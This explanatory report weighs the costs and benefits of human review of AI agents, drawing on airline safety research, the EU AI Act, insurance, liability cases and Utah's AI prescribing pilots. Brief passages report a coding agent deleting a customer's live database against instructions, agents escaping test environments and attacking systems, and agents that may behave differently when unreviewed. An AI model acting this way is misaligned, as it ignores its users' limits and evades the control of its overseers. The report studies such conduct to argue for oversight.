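Airlines have an obvious reason to prevent crashes, but research on whether financial trouble makes them less safe is inconsistent.

- Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found more accidents when profits were lower, particularly at smaller carriers.
- *Safety, profitability and the load factor for airlines in the USA* found some evidence that profitability affects accidents, but its tests of the two factors alone showed no effect.
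- Madsen, in research that BYU (Brigham Young University) describes, studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Accidents were most likely when profits were close to the airline's target. For every 10% that profits deviated from the target, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely.

Like Caskey and Ozel, Madsen found that the danger was greatest when a target was within reach. This result may also explain why other researchers found little link between profitability and accidents. If accidents are less common at both very profitable and very unprofitable airlines, a study that looks for a straight-line relationship can miss the pattern.

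Another difficulty is that accidents are rare. Suppose financial pressure raises accidents by 10% in one of two equally large groups of airlines. A researcher would need about 1,600 accidents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Studies of safety spending avoid some of this problem. *Financial condition, safety investment and accident propensity in the US airline industry* (Wang, Hofer and Dresner, 2013) got stronger results than earlier research by treating safety investment as the link between an airline's finances and its accidents.

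A company that wants to know whether cutting AI review has done harm faces the same difficulty. It will learn sooner by planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them than by waiting for a serious failure.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

The injury studies support the idea that financial pressure reduces human review of AI systems. They offer much less evidence on whether that pressure leads companies to choose agents over assistive tools. Automation can even be a safety measure when a machine takes over a dangerous task.

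The studies examined earnings targets, debt, cash and prices, which put pressure on a whole company rather than on one project. None tested an ROI requirement. An earnings target is probably the closest match, because it also rewards savings that show up soon. A company that is short of cash may cut safety spending that its managers know would pay for itself, whereas a finance department with an ROI rule may leave the benefit out of its calculation.

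The pressure to cut AI review could be stronger than the pressure to cut safety spending. Many American employers must log injuries and show the log to inspectors, and those with more injuries generally pay more for workers' compensation insurance. Caskey and Ozel found that such costs affect injury rates. Among firms that barely reached their forecasts, injury rates were more than 6% lower where unions were strong and 4.8% lower in states with high insurance premiums. Firms that relied on government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record, also had fewer injuries. Many AI errors bring none of these costs, and insurance for them is less established.

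People who get hurt at work usually know it, though they may be afraid to say so. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) found that injuries fell substantially in states that stopped employers from firing workers for claiming compensation or reporting dangers. By contrast, someone whose insurance claim an AI agent wrongly rejects may never learn of the mistake, and can't demand higher pay for the risk, as a miner can. Pollution is a better parallel for harm to outsiders. Thomas and colleagues, whose work UCLA Anderson Review summarizes, found that US firms released 15% more toxins when they were close to their earnings forecasts.

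The injury studies may be a poor guide to the worst case, because safety law limits how much protection an employer can remove, and the studies measure what happens within those limits. Where no law or contract requires human review, a company can remove all of it. With ten reviewers, the claims office's expected loss is $0.2m a year. If pressure raised that loss by 12%, about the increase in injuries that Caskey and Ozel report in their blog post, it would rise by $24,000. Dismissing all ten reviewers would raise it by $1.3m.

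AI review may also become cheaper without losing much of its effectiveness, which is not true of much physical protection. A factory with 100 dangerous machines needs a guard on every one, and leaving 90 bare to save money would expose workers. In the invoice example, a good automated monitor and a random sample replaced about nine-tenths of the human review and still caught most errors. A smaller review budget is therefore weaker evidence of danger than a missing machine guard. To tell whether financial pressure has made an AI system less safe, researchers would have to measure the errors that get through, as the injury studies measured injuries rather than safety budgets.

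## Laws, insurance and failures that make oversight pay

Employers face outside pressure to prevent injuries, and similar pressure is starting to build around AI. A legislature can forbid companies from running an agent without human review, a court can make the agent's errors more expensive for them, and an insurer can charge them less when people supervise the agent.

By finance's figures, the agent in the claims office earned $1.5m a year with ten reviewers and $2.3m without them. Laws, insurance or failures would have to cut the unreviewed agent's earnings by more than $0.8m a year to make the reviewed agent more profitable. The amounts for court awards and premiums below are made up.

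| Finance's net result per year | Agent with ten reviewers | Agent without reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| No outside pressure | $1.5m | $2.3m |
| The law requires human review | $1.5m | Not allowed |
| Finance expects $1m a year in court awards and fines if nobody reviews | $1.5m | $1.3m |
| An insurer charges $0.1m with reviewers and $1.1m without | $1.4m | $1.2m |

None of these changes helps the assistive tool, which still loses $0.06m a year by finance's figures. Such outside pressure mostly affects how much review a company pays for, not which kind of system it buys.

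### What the EU's AI Act requires

Most duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. The others are listed in Annex III, which includes systems that screen job applicants, score people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. Settling car or home insurance claims is not on the list, so these duties might not apply to an agent like the one in the claims office.

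The company that develops a high-risk system, called the provider, has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, the people who do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
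- interrupt it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires, roughly, that people can see, understand, stop and undo what a system does. The measures must also fit the system's risks and level of autonomy, so a provider that gives an agent more freedom will usually have to build in more control. Article 14 sets a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

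The company that uses the system, called the deployer, has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it seems to present a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months.

Article 26 lets deployers organize their own staff and sets no minimum review time per case. If the claims agent were high-risk, the insurer could assign one reviewer at $80,000 to do the work of ten, and finance would still calculate a gain of about $2.2m. A regulator could object that one person can't oversee so many claims, but would have to prove it. Telling reviewers about automation bias isn't much protection either, since training didn't eliminate it among the physicians in the Pakistani trial.

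The Act may also influence which kind of system a company buys, because compliance costs can give a more limited tool a measurable financial advantage. A system on the list is not high-risk if it only does a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision, unless it profiles people. Software that sorts application forms by date might be exempt, but an agent that rejects applicants would not. A tool that ranks applicants would also be high-risk, even if a person made every decision.

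### Late deadlines and late fines

These duties do not apply yet. Many were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Both articles will now apply from December 2, 2027, to systems on the Annex III list and from August 2, 2028, to those in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* and its page on Article 26.

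The delay happened partly because the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, one standard had been published and the rest were still in development.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only postpone the Act's demands on high-risk systems. She considers those demands excessive. People who consider them reasonable have a different reason to object, because the delay lets companies use these systems for longer without the required oversight.

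The delay matters more when a finance department judges projects by payback. An agent that a company starts using in January 2027 will pay for itself before the December deadline if payback takes ten months. The Act also generally exempts systems on the market before the deadline until their design changes significantly, which gives private companies another reason to buy early.

A deployer that breaches Article 26 can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Operator Obligations 2026 Compliance Guide*. Even a large fine may not change the business case for review if the fine is unlikely. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that claimants bear half of the losses that review prevents. Review then saves the insurer $0.65m a year but costs $0.8m. If dropping review could also lead to a $15m fine,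 it is worth paying for when it lowers the yearly chance of that fine by more than one percentage point.

If the fine arrives five years after the breach and the company discounts at 15% a year, the fine costs the equivalent of only about $7.5m today. Review then has to lower the chance of a fine by about two percentage points to pay for itself. A manager who expects to change jobs in two years may ignore the fine. Nobody can yet estimate the chance of a fine from past cases, because regulators haven't begun to enforce these duties.

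### When a person has to make the decision

Some US states have gone further than the AI Act for health insurance. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a physician or another qualified clinician to decide that a treatment is not medically necessary, and insurers there may not let software deny, delay or change care on that ground. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review such denials individually and exercise independent medical judgment.

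These laws restrict denials but let software approve care. This makes sense because the insurer pays for a wrong approval, while a wrong denial mostly harms the patient.

If an insurer denies 10,000 requests a year and a doctor spends 15 minutes on each, the reviews take 2,500 hours, or about one and a half full-time jobs. At the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly averaged, the reviews take just over three hours. Those doctors signed every denial, so a law that only requires a doctor's decision might not have changed much. A duty to exercise independent judgment gives regulators a stronger case, but they would still need records of how long each doctor had the file open.

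In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another US bank regulator, told banks to subject the models they use in decisions to "effective challenge." By this they meant criticism from informed people with the incentive, competence and influence to get a model changed. A reviewer who risks discipline for disagreeing with an algorithm, as naviHealth's staff reportedly did, would lack the incentive and influence. The regulators wrote this guidance for statistical models, long before banks had AI agents.

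Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a bank that follows the financial rules on internal governance automatically meets the duty to monitor a high-risk AI system. This spares the bank some duplicate work, but its monitoring will only be as good as its ordinary governance. The bank still has to assign competent people to oversee the system.

Courts can also treat a decision as automated when a human formally makes it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, which calculated scores and left the lending decision to banks. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. European data protection law restricts such decisions, so the restrictions still apply when a bank employee routinely follows the score.

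### Why airliners still have two pilots

In aviation, anyone who wants to remove a crew member has to show that flying will be as safe as before. EU rules require at least two pilots on commercial jets. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one of them fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, which could let long-haul flights carry fewer pilots.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this would be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit throughout. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) uses earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey and two simulator experiments to examine what the second pilot does and whether something else could do it.

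- A pilot notices that a colleague is incapacitated after about 90 seconds on average, according to a simulation they cite. They found no equipment that was equally reliable, especially when the colleague is only partly incapacitated.
- Pilots check each other's decisions. In one simulated scenario, a pilot flying alone made a mistake in choosing an airport to divert to, and the error was corrected only after the other pilot returned.
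- A pilot who has just woken up can think less clearly for up to 35 minutes. The test procedure kept that pilot out of decisions for 15 minutes, but most participants had difficulty following it.

The difficulty with the 15-minute rule shows why a safeguard needs testing with the people who will use it. The rule was meant to keep a sleepy pilot out of decisions, but a captain who wakes to an emergency will want to take part.

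Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate that flying with fewer than two pilots is as safe as flying with two. EASA says manufacturers will have to prove the benefit of new cockpit technology on two-pilot flights before it considers smaller crews. It has postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*).

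The financial case was also weak. Rutten and colleagues expected airlines to pay for more automation, new procedures and training, but to see no economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' flight time. They saw no sign of that.

The study didn't establish that flying with one pilot at the controls is more dangerous. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they planned, and at least one of the experiments had few participants. Requiring proof in advance can also delay useful technology. Dubois writes in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that without support from regulators, projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly, which develops advanced cockpit automation, may remain at the research stage for years.

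If the claims office had to pass this test, its manager would run the agent with reviewers, count the errors they caught, and dismiss the reviewers only if they caught almost none. In an ordinary business case, the reviewers have to show that they are worth their pay.

The test of equal safety can be too strict, however. In the version of the claims office that handled only small claims, dropping the reviewers raised the expected loss from $0.2m to $0.6m but saved $0.8m. The test would forbid dropping them, even though the company could compensate everyone affected and still save money. It makes more sense for airline passengers, because nobody can compensate them for a fatal crash.

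### When courts hold companies responsible

A company can't avoid responsibility by blaming its software. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes it as a settled principle that AI agents are tools and that the law attributes their actions to their owners.

A Canadian tribunal applied similar reasoning in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer and that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but the case is a clear example of a company having to pay for what its AI system said.

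Liability gives a company a reason to prevent errors, but not necessarily to hire reviewers. Suppose one in 2,000 conversations with an airline's chatbot leads to a payment of C$800, an average of 40 cents per conversation. If an employee who costs C$30 an hour spent two minutes checking each conversation, the review would cost C$1 per conversation. The airline would do better to correct the chatbot or limit it to quoting the official policy.

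When outsiders bear part of the harm, the effect of liability depends on how many of them go to court. In the claims office where claimants bear half of the losses, review prevents $0.65m in harm to them each year. If they could recover about 23% of such losses from the insurer, review would save the insurer $0.8m a year, enough to cover the reviewers' pay. If only one in ten wronged claimants sued and won, the court would have to award each of them 2.3 times their loss to reach that level. Making the insurer bear the whole harm would require awards of ten times the loss, but courts generally compensate claimants for what they lost rather than award multiples of it.

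The company that uses an agent may not be the one that pays when the agent causes harm. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a likely dispute in which the customer blames the developer and the developer says the customer set up the agent badly. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant's discrimination claim go ahead against Workday, whose software employers used to screen applicants. The judge allowed the claim on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' legal agent, but didn't decide whether the software had discriminated.

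If vendors pay for errors, they have more reason to build safe agents, but their customers have less reason to review them. In Catalini and colleagues' model, liability raises the budget for checking, but that result would then depend on whether the vendor or the customer is liable.

### What happens when an insurer won't pay

Insurance can weaken the case for human review. Lawyer Alana McMullin explains in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that ordinary liability policies may cover AI losses simply because they don't exclude them.

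Suppose the claims office has a policy that would cover the agent's rare $50m mistake, and the premium is the same with or without reviewers. The company then bears only the everyday errors, which cost $0.5m a year. Reviewers cost $0.8m, which is more than even perfect ones could save. If the insurer excludes AI losses, the company also bears the $1m expected loss from the rare mistake, and review pays for itself again. An exclusion can therefore improve oversight, provided that the finance department notices it and updates the business case.

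Insurers now have standard wording for such exclusions. Verisk, which writes forms that many American insurers use, introduced three exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes Verisk's definition of generative AI, which is broad enough to include any trained system that can create text or code. The exclusions apply to injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, so they matter more to a company whose AI gives dangerous instructions than to one whose agent miscalculates a payment.

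The insurer Berkley has a wider exclusion for policies that cover professional errors and directors' liability. It applies to almost any use of AI and extends to a company's own AI policies and procedures. A company that failed to supervise its AI agent might therefore be unable to recover the loss.

It is unclear how much effect these exclusions have had. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) notes that Verisk's forms are optional and that cyber or property policies may still cover some AI losses. According to Insurance Journal, nobody knew in July 2026 how many insurers were adopting the forms, and no court had settled how to interpret them.

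Other insurers may limit cover for AI losses rather than exclude them. Life Insurance International reports that QBE and Beazley would cap payouts for certain AI losses at roughly 10% of a policy's value, according to documents seen by the Financial Times. Beazley said its changes were still in development and not part of any active policy. QBE said it was "not retreating" from AI risks.

Insurers have some reason to worry. Rooprai and Saini (2026), in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed cases in which their agents escaped test environments and attacked companies' systems, without reported damage. AI-related lawsuits rose 978% from 2021 to 2025, according to a study by the insurance broker Gallagher that Insurance Journal cites. But most of the litigation so far has been about issues such as copyright, privacy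 and discrimination, so the increase doesn't show that companies are paying more for agents' everyday mistakes.

### Policies written for AI

Other insurers are selling the protection that general policies may no longer provide. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* that one of them, Cowbell, launched a policy for small and medium-sized companies that use AI agents. According to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, separate AI liability policies cover losses of $2 million to $50 million and cost from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year.

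At those prices, a discount is unlikely to pay for many reviewers. The claims office's ten reviewers cost $0.8m a year, so even waiving the whole premium would probably not cover their pay. A discount could more easily pay for one person to check a sample, or for better logs.

An insurer has more influence if it refuses to cover an agent that lacks certain controls. The startup AIUC sells insurance for agents and has built its business around a safety framework called AIUC-1 (Fortune, 2025). CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists the framework's requirements, which include testing before deployment, monitoring, and an alert system that flags high-risk outputs for human review.

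That puts a human on the loop. A company could install the alerts and give nobody time to read them, so much depends on whether the auditor checks what happens after an alert. Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance* reports that insurers are also looking at what an agent has permission to do and what safeguards apply before it acts. Strict limits on an agent may do more good than a tired reviewer, so it can make sense for insurers to ask for limits first.

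Insurers can't offer a fair discount for employing reviewers without knowing how much the reviewers reduce losses. In comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC proposed that reports of AI incidents record whether human oversight failed and which control prevented or limited the loss. If companies reported this consistently, insurers could eventually compare losses with and without review. AIUC would benefit, since it sells the insurance, but companies could also use the figures to decide how many reviewers to employ.

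Rare failures are harder to insure because many companies run agents on the same few models, so one fault could cause thousands of claims at once, more than an insurer could pay. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the American think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for such catastrophic losses and that governments license independent organizations to verify the safety of AI systems. Without that verification, a backstop could weaken the incentive to pay for oversight, as did the policy that covered the $50m mistake whether or not the office had reviewers.

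### Companies that brought people back

Sometimes a company finds out for itself that it cut too many jobs. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia told its union that it would remove 90 jobs, including 45 that it planned to replace with an AI voice bot, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The union replied that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*.

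The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank reversed the 45 job cuts. It admitted to Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (*CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*). The bank also conceded that workloads had increased, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025).

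People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles* reports a reduction of 2,000 calls a week, which the union disputed. Even that reduction would hardly have justified the cuts. If an average call takes six minutes, 2,000 calls take 200 hours, or between five and six full-time jobs. For 2,000 calls to fill 45 jobs of 37.5 hours a week, each would have to last about 50 minutes. The bank may have expected calls to fall further, or counted other work. But the example shows that a hard benefit can be as doubtful as a soft one, because the bank could verify the salaries it would save and still be wrong about whether it needed the people.

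Neither the bank nor the union appears to have published weekly call counts, and the accounts of the dispute don't report how often the voice bot gave wrong answers. The 45 employees answered calls and did not check the bot's work. The reversal is therefore good evidence that the bank overestimated its savings, but little evidence about whether it supervised its AI well enough. It also depended on employees who knew what was happening to the workload and had a union to represent them, advantages that customers who got wrong answers from the bot lacked.

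The Swedish payments company Klarna offers more direct evidence about financial pressure. In February 2024 it said its AI assistant handled two-thirds of customer service chats, did the work of 700 full-time agents and would improve profits by $40 million that year. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight when organizing customer service, and that this had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting agents so that customers could always speak to a person.

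Siemiatkowski blamed the weight Klarna had given to costs, and a strict ROI test encourages the same weighting. But Klarna did not publish a measure of how far quality had fallen, and it kept the assistant. By late 2025 it estimated that the assistant was doing the work of about 850 agents. Klarna seems to have decided that it needed some people as well, rather than that automation had been a mistake. Information Age also names IBM as a company that rehired staff after replacing human resources employees with AI. IBM's chief executive has described the new jobs as mainly in programming and sales, so IBM may have changed whom it employs rather than reversed its decision.

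Cases like these can't show how often companies regret replacing people. Reversals make news, while a company whose agent works well has little reason to announce it. Some companies with unhappy customers will also keep the savings and say nothing. To estimate the share that reverse, researchers would have to start with a list of companies that cut jobs and follow all of them.

### Controls added after an agent's mistake

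Replacing customer service staff is different from removing the people who approve an agent's actions. Two incidents at software companies are closer to the second case.

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to make no further changes. Replit's chief executive called this unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. The company would also add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change code.

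Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had an outage in December 2025 after engineers let its AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes to a live system. AWS blamed badly configured access permissions rather than the AI, but it began requiring a colleague's review for access to live systems.

Both companies announced what they would change, but not how many errors the changes later prevented. Replit's separation of databases is mostly one-time engineering work, and it protects users even when nobody is watching. AWS's rule takes a second engineer's time whenever someone needs access, so a manager looking for savings is more likely to drop it.

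## Ways to include oversight in the investment decision

AWS and Replit added controls after their agents caused problems. A company can instead plan oversight when it decides whether to buy an agent. It can estimate what review is worth, fund the agent and its reviewers together, give the agent more freedom in stages, audit the results, or let risk staff refuse the project. Much of the evidence on these methods comes from theoretical models and from Utah, which is testing AI systems that prescribe medicine.

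### Estimate what review is worth

In the experiment on promoting engineers, neither attribute had an advantage when both appeared as numbers. A figure for expected losses might therefore get review a fairer hearing next to a figure for salaries. An analyst could produce one in four steps:

1. List the errors the agent could make, such as paying a supplier twice.
2. Give a low and a high estimate of how often each error happens and what it costs.
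3. Estimate what share of the errors reviewers would catch.
4. Compare the prevented losses with the cost of review, and find the point at which the decision changes.

The team with 10,000 invoices a month, 100 of them wrong, would need 500 hours to check every invoice, which costs €20,000 at €40 an hour. If an error that gets through costs between €50 and €600 on average, and reviewers catch 60% to 90% of errors, review prevents between €3,000 and €54,000 in losses a month, so the team can't yet tell whether review saves money. But if reviewers catch 75%, review breaks even when the average error costs about €267. The team can compare that figure with what past errors cost, which is more useful than arguing over a single estimate.

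The same reasoning applies to a single invoice. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) shows that review pays if

q < 1 − r − c/L

Suppose a check costs €2 and leaves a 1% probability that an error remains. A person should then check an invoice when the system's probability of being right is below 89% if an error would cost €20, 98% if it would cost €200 and 98.9% if it would cost €2,000. If an agent is 95% likely to be right, a person should therefore check the invoice when an error would cost €200 but not when it would cost €20. A company that uses the same confidence threshold for every invoice will check too many with small potential losses or too few with large ones.

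Errors can also spread when an agent builds on its own unchecked work. In a model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is

a* = (c − h) / (2βh)

When the expected harm from one unreviewed action (h) is less than the cost of reviewing it (c), a company can still save money by reviewing some actions if errors spread. In the model, β measures how strongly they spread. With c = €2, h = €0.60 and β = 1.5, the company would do best to leave 78% of actions unreviewed. If h rises to €1.60, the share falls to 8%. Without spreading, the company would do best to review nothing in either case. Few companies will have measured β, so the model is more useful for showing why partial review can save money than for setting a review budget.

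Incident records can help with the list of errors. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure. All 12 occurred at both low and high autonomy but took different forms, so an assistive tool's record is an imperfect guide to how an agent will fail. Nor can these records be used to measure how often agents fail, because nobody files a report when a task goes well.

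To estimate an agent's error rate, a company can test the agent in what *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) calls shadow mode, in which the agent proposes and a person decides. The test should cover whole tasks, because an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps without an error only about 36% of the time, if the errors are independent. *The Checking Problem* (2026) recommends running the same input three times and checking that the passages the system cites exist, which costs almost nothing. However, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list every way a flexible agent might fail, and that reliable test coverage costs too much for most companies.

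### Precise figures and interested estimators

A precise estimate of how much human review AI agents need can depend on a single guess. *READY or Not* (2026) studied when agents are reliable enough to deploy. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases that needed review by 23 percentage points, to 76%.

The quality of the reviewers can matter as much as the quality of the AI. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system that flags possible errors in American food aid for people to correct. The simulation normally assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect and that people correct 80% of the real errors it flags. With either figure lowered to 60%, 17 jurisdictions could still reach the error target by reviewing only flagged cases. A pilot that measures only the AI's accuracy would miss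 the effect of the reviewers' accuracy.

Small changes in an estimate can have large effects near the break-even point. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested AI reviewers that checked AI-written drafts against companies' financial statements. In 540 sessions, almost every reviewer checked either everything or nothing, and they switched between the two near the point where the costs in their instructions broke even. This matters to a company that uses AI to check AI, though the experiment doesn't show how people behave. If the instructions understate the cost of an error, the reviewer may stop checking. Estimating that cost as a range doesn't prevent this, but it lets the company see that the decision is close.

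The manager who wants the agent shouldn't be the only person estimating the losses it could cause. In Utah, companies can propose safety benchmarks, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates the field must approve them, with advice from clinicians, and then publish them, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A company could likewise have its risk staff make a separate estimate and show the committee both figures. If the two differ by a factor of ten, the committee will know that nobody has a reliable estimate.

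### Approve the agent and its reviewers together

Even a good estimate won't keep reviewers in place if someone can cut them a year later without going back to the committee. Investment proposals often separate the cash flow analysis from a narrative about everything else, as Harris, Northcott and colleagues (2018) note in *Multi-Dimensional Performance Frameworks and Strategic Investment Decisions*. If the case for reviewers appears only in the narrative, a committee can approve the agent for its cash flows and leave the reviewers to a later staffing decision.

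With a joint budget, a manager requests one sum for the agent and its reviewers, and the approval specifies how much review the agent must have. A manager who wants less review has to submit a new business case that includes the extra expected loss from reducing it.

There seem to be no published results from companies that do this. The closest parallel is Utah's agreement with Nolla Health, a company whose AI prescribes acne treatments. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) puts the company's safety protocol in the same document as its permission to operate. The permission lasts 12 months, and all parties must sign any change to the protocol, so Nolla can't decide on its own to drop its reviewing physicians after a bad quarter.

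Utah has already revised its agreement with another company, Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. At first, Doctronic could request lighter review after pharmacies had filled 250 prescriptions in total. It now needs 250 in each group of medications. The same procedure could also loosen the requirement.

A joint budget protects spending on review, but reviewers still have less time for each claim as the number of claims grows. The approval should set review hours per thousand claims, or the share of planted errors that reviewers must catch. It should also expire, because otherwise the company may keep paying for review after the agent has stopped needing it. Because reviewers' pay lowers the project's ROI, a manager has a reason to request too few reviewers from the start.

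### Release autonomy in stages

A company doesn't have to decide on day one how much freedom an agent will eventually have. Nolla's one-year pilot is due to end on October 5, 2027. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out.
- For a stage covering 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions afterward, every day.
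- After that, a physician reviews a sample each week.

The AI can choose only from approved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it doesn't treat severe acne.

The Utah office describes the requirements differently. Two independent physicians must approve every prescription at first, followed by weekly reviews and then monthly samples of at least 10%. A pilot can apply to leave full review only after hundreds of cases in which the physicians and the AI agreed at least 95% of the time. The AI must also have missed no "hard stops," which are rules requiring it to block a case or hand it to a person, for example because the patient is pregnant. A company would have trouble producing hundreds of cases from only 100 patients, so the protection provided by the first stage depends on these details.

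Both versions tie the amount of review to experience with the system. In the Utah office's version, a missed benchmark stops the move to lighter review, and a severe adverse event puts physicians back in charge of every prescription. Many corporate pilots could copy that last rule, since a company that plans only how to loosen review will have to improvise when something goes wrong.

Nolla still has a financial incentive to reduce review. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the company's service starts at $4.99 a month. If a physician costs $150 an hour, two minutes of review use up a month's fee. Nolla therefore has good reason to want to leave the first stage quickly, so it matters that the company can't make that decision alone.

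Sampling also gives individual patients little protection. If the AI writes 100 prescriptions a week, 1% of them are wrong and physicians check 10%, they will come across an error about once every ten weeks. By then, about nine other wrong prescriptions will have gone out.

### What a run of error-free cases proves

Suppose each case has the same probability p of an error, and errors are independent. The probability of n cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that n clean cases leave plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 5%:

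(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. It is good for more than about 30 cases.

| Cases without an error | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If physicians find nothing wrong with the prescriptions for Nolla's first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean about 15 of the next 500 patients getting a wrong prescription. If physicians find one error among the first 100, that upper limit rises to about 4.7%.

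Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that nobody observed in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. But *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before drawing conclusions from their absence. If reviewers notice only half of an agent's errors and find none in 100 cases, the true error rate could still plausibly be about 6%.

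*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) gives other reasons for caution. The cases aren't independent, they may not resemble the ones the agent will handle later, and the agent may fail at a different rate when its actions aren't reviewed. Even a low failure rate per action can add up. If 0.5% of actions fail, 1,000 unattended actions will produce five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one.

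The number of relevant cases may be much smaller than the total. If only 20 of 500 patients should have triggered a hard stop, a system that catches all 20 could still plausibly have a miss rate of up to 14%. And no realistic trial can rule out the claims agent's $50m mistake, which has a 2% chance of happening each year. The office would need almost 150 years without the mistake to conclude with 95% confidence that the yearly chance was below 2%. For failures like this, a cap on what the agent can do in a day protects better than a longer trial.

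### When the reviewers disagree with the AI

Human reviewers seldom agree with an AI in every case of a real trial, so someone has to decide how much disagreement is acceptable. Utah set numeric limits for Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second.

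Doctronic's early results depend on how agreement is counted. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew a prescription. When a physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. With this step, at least one physician approved the renewal in 97% of cases. Because the second physician saw only the disagreements, the extra review could only raise the agreement rate. A fairer test would also send some of the approved renewals to a second physician. The physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

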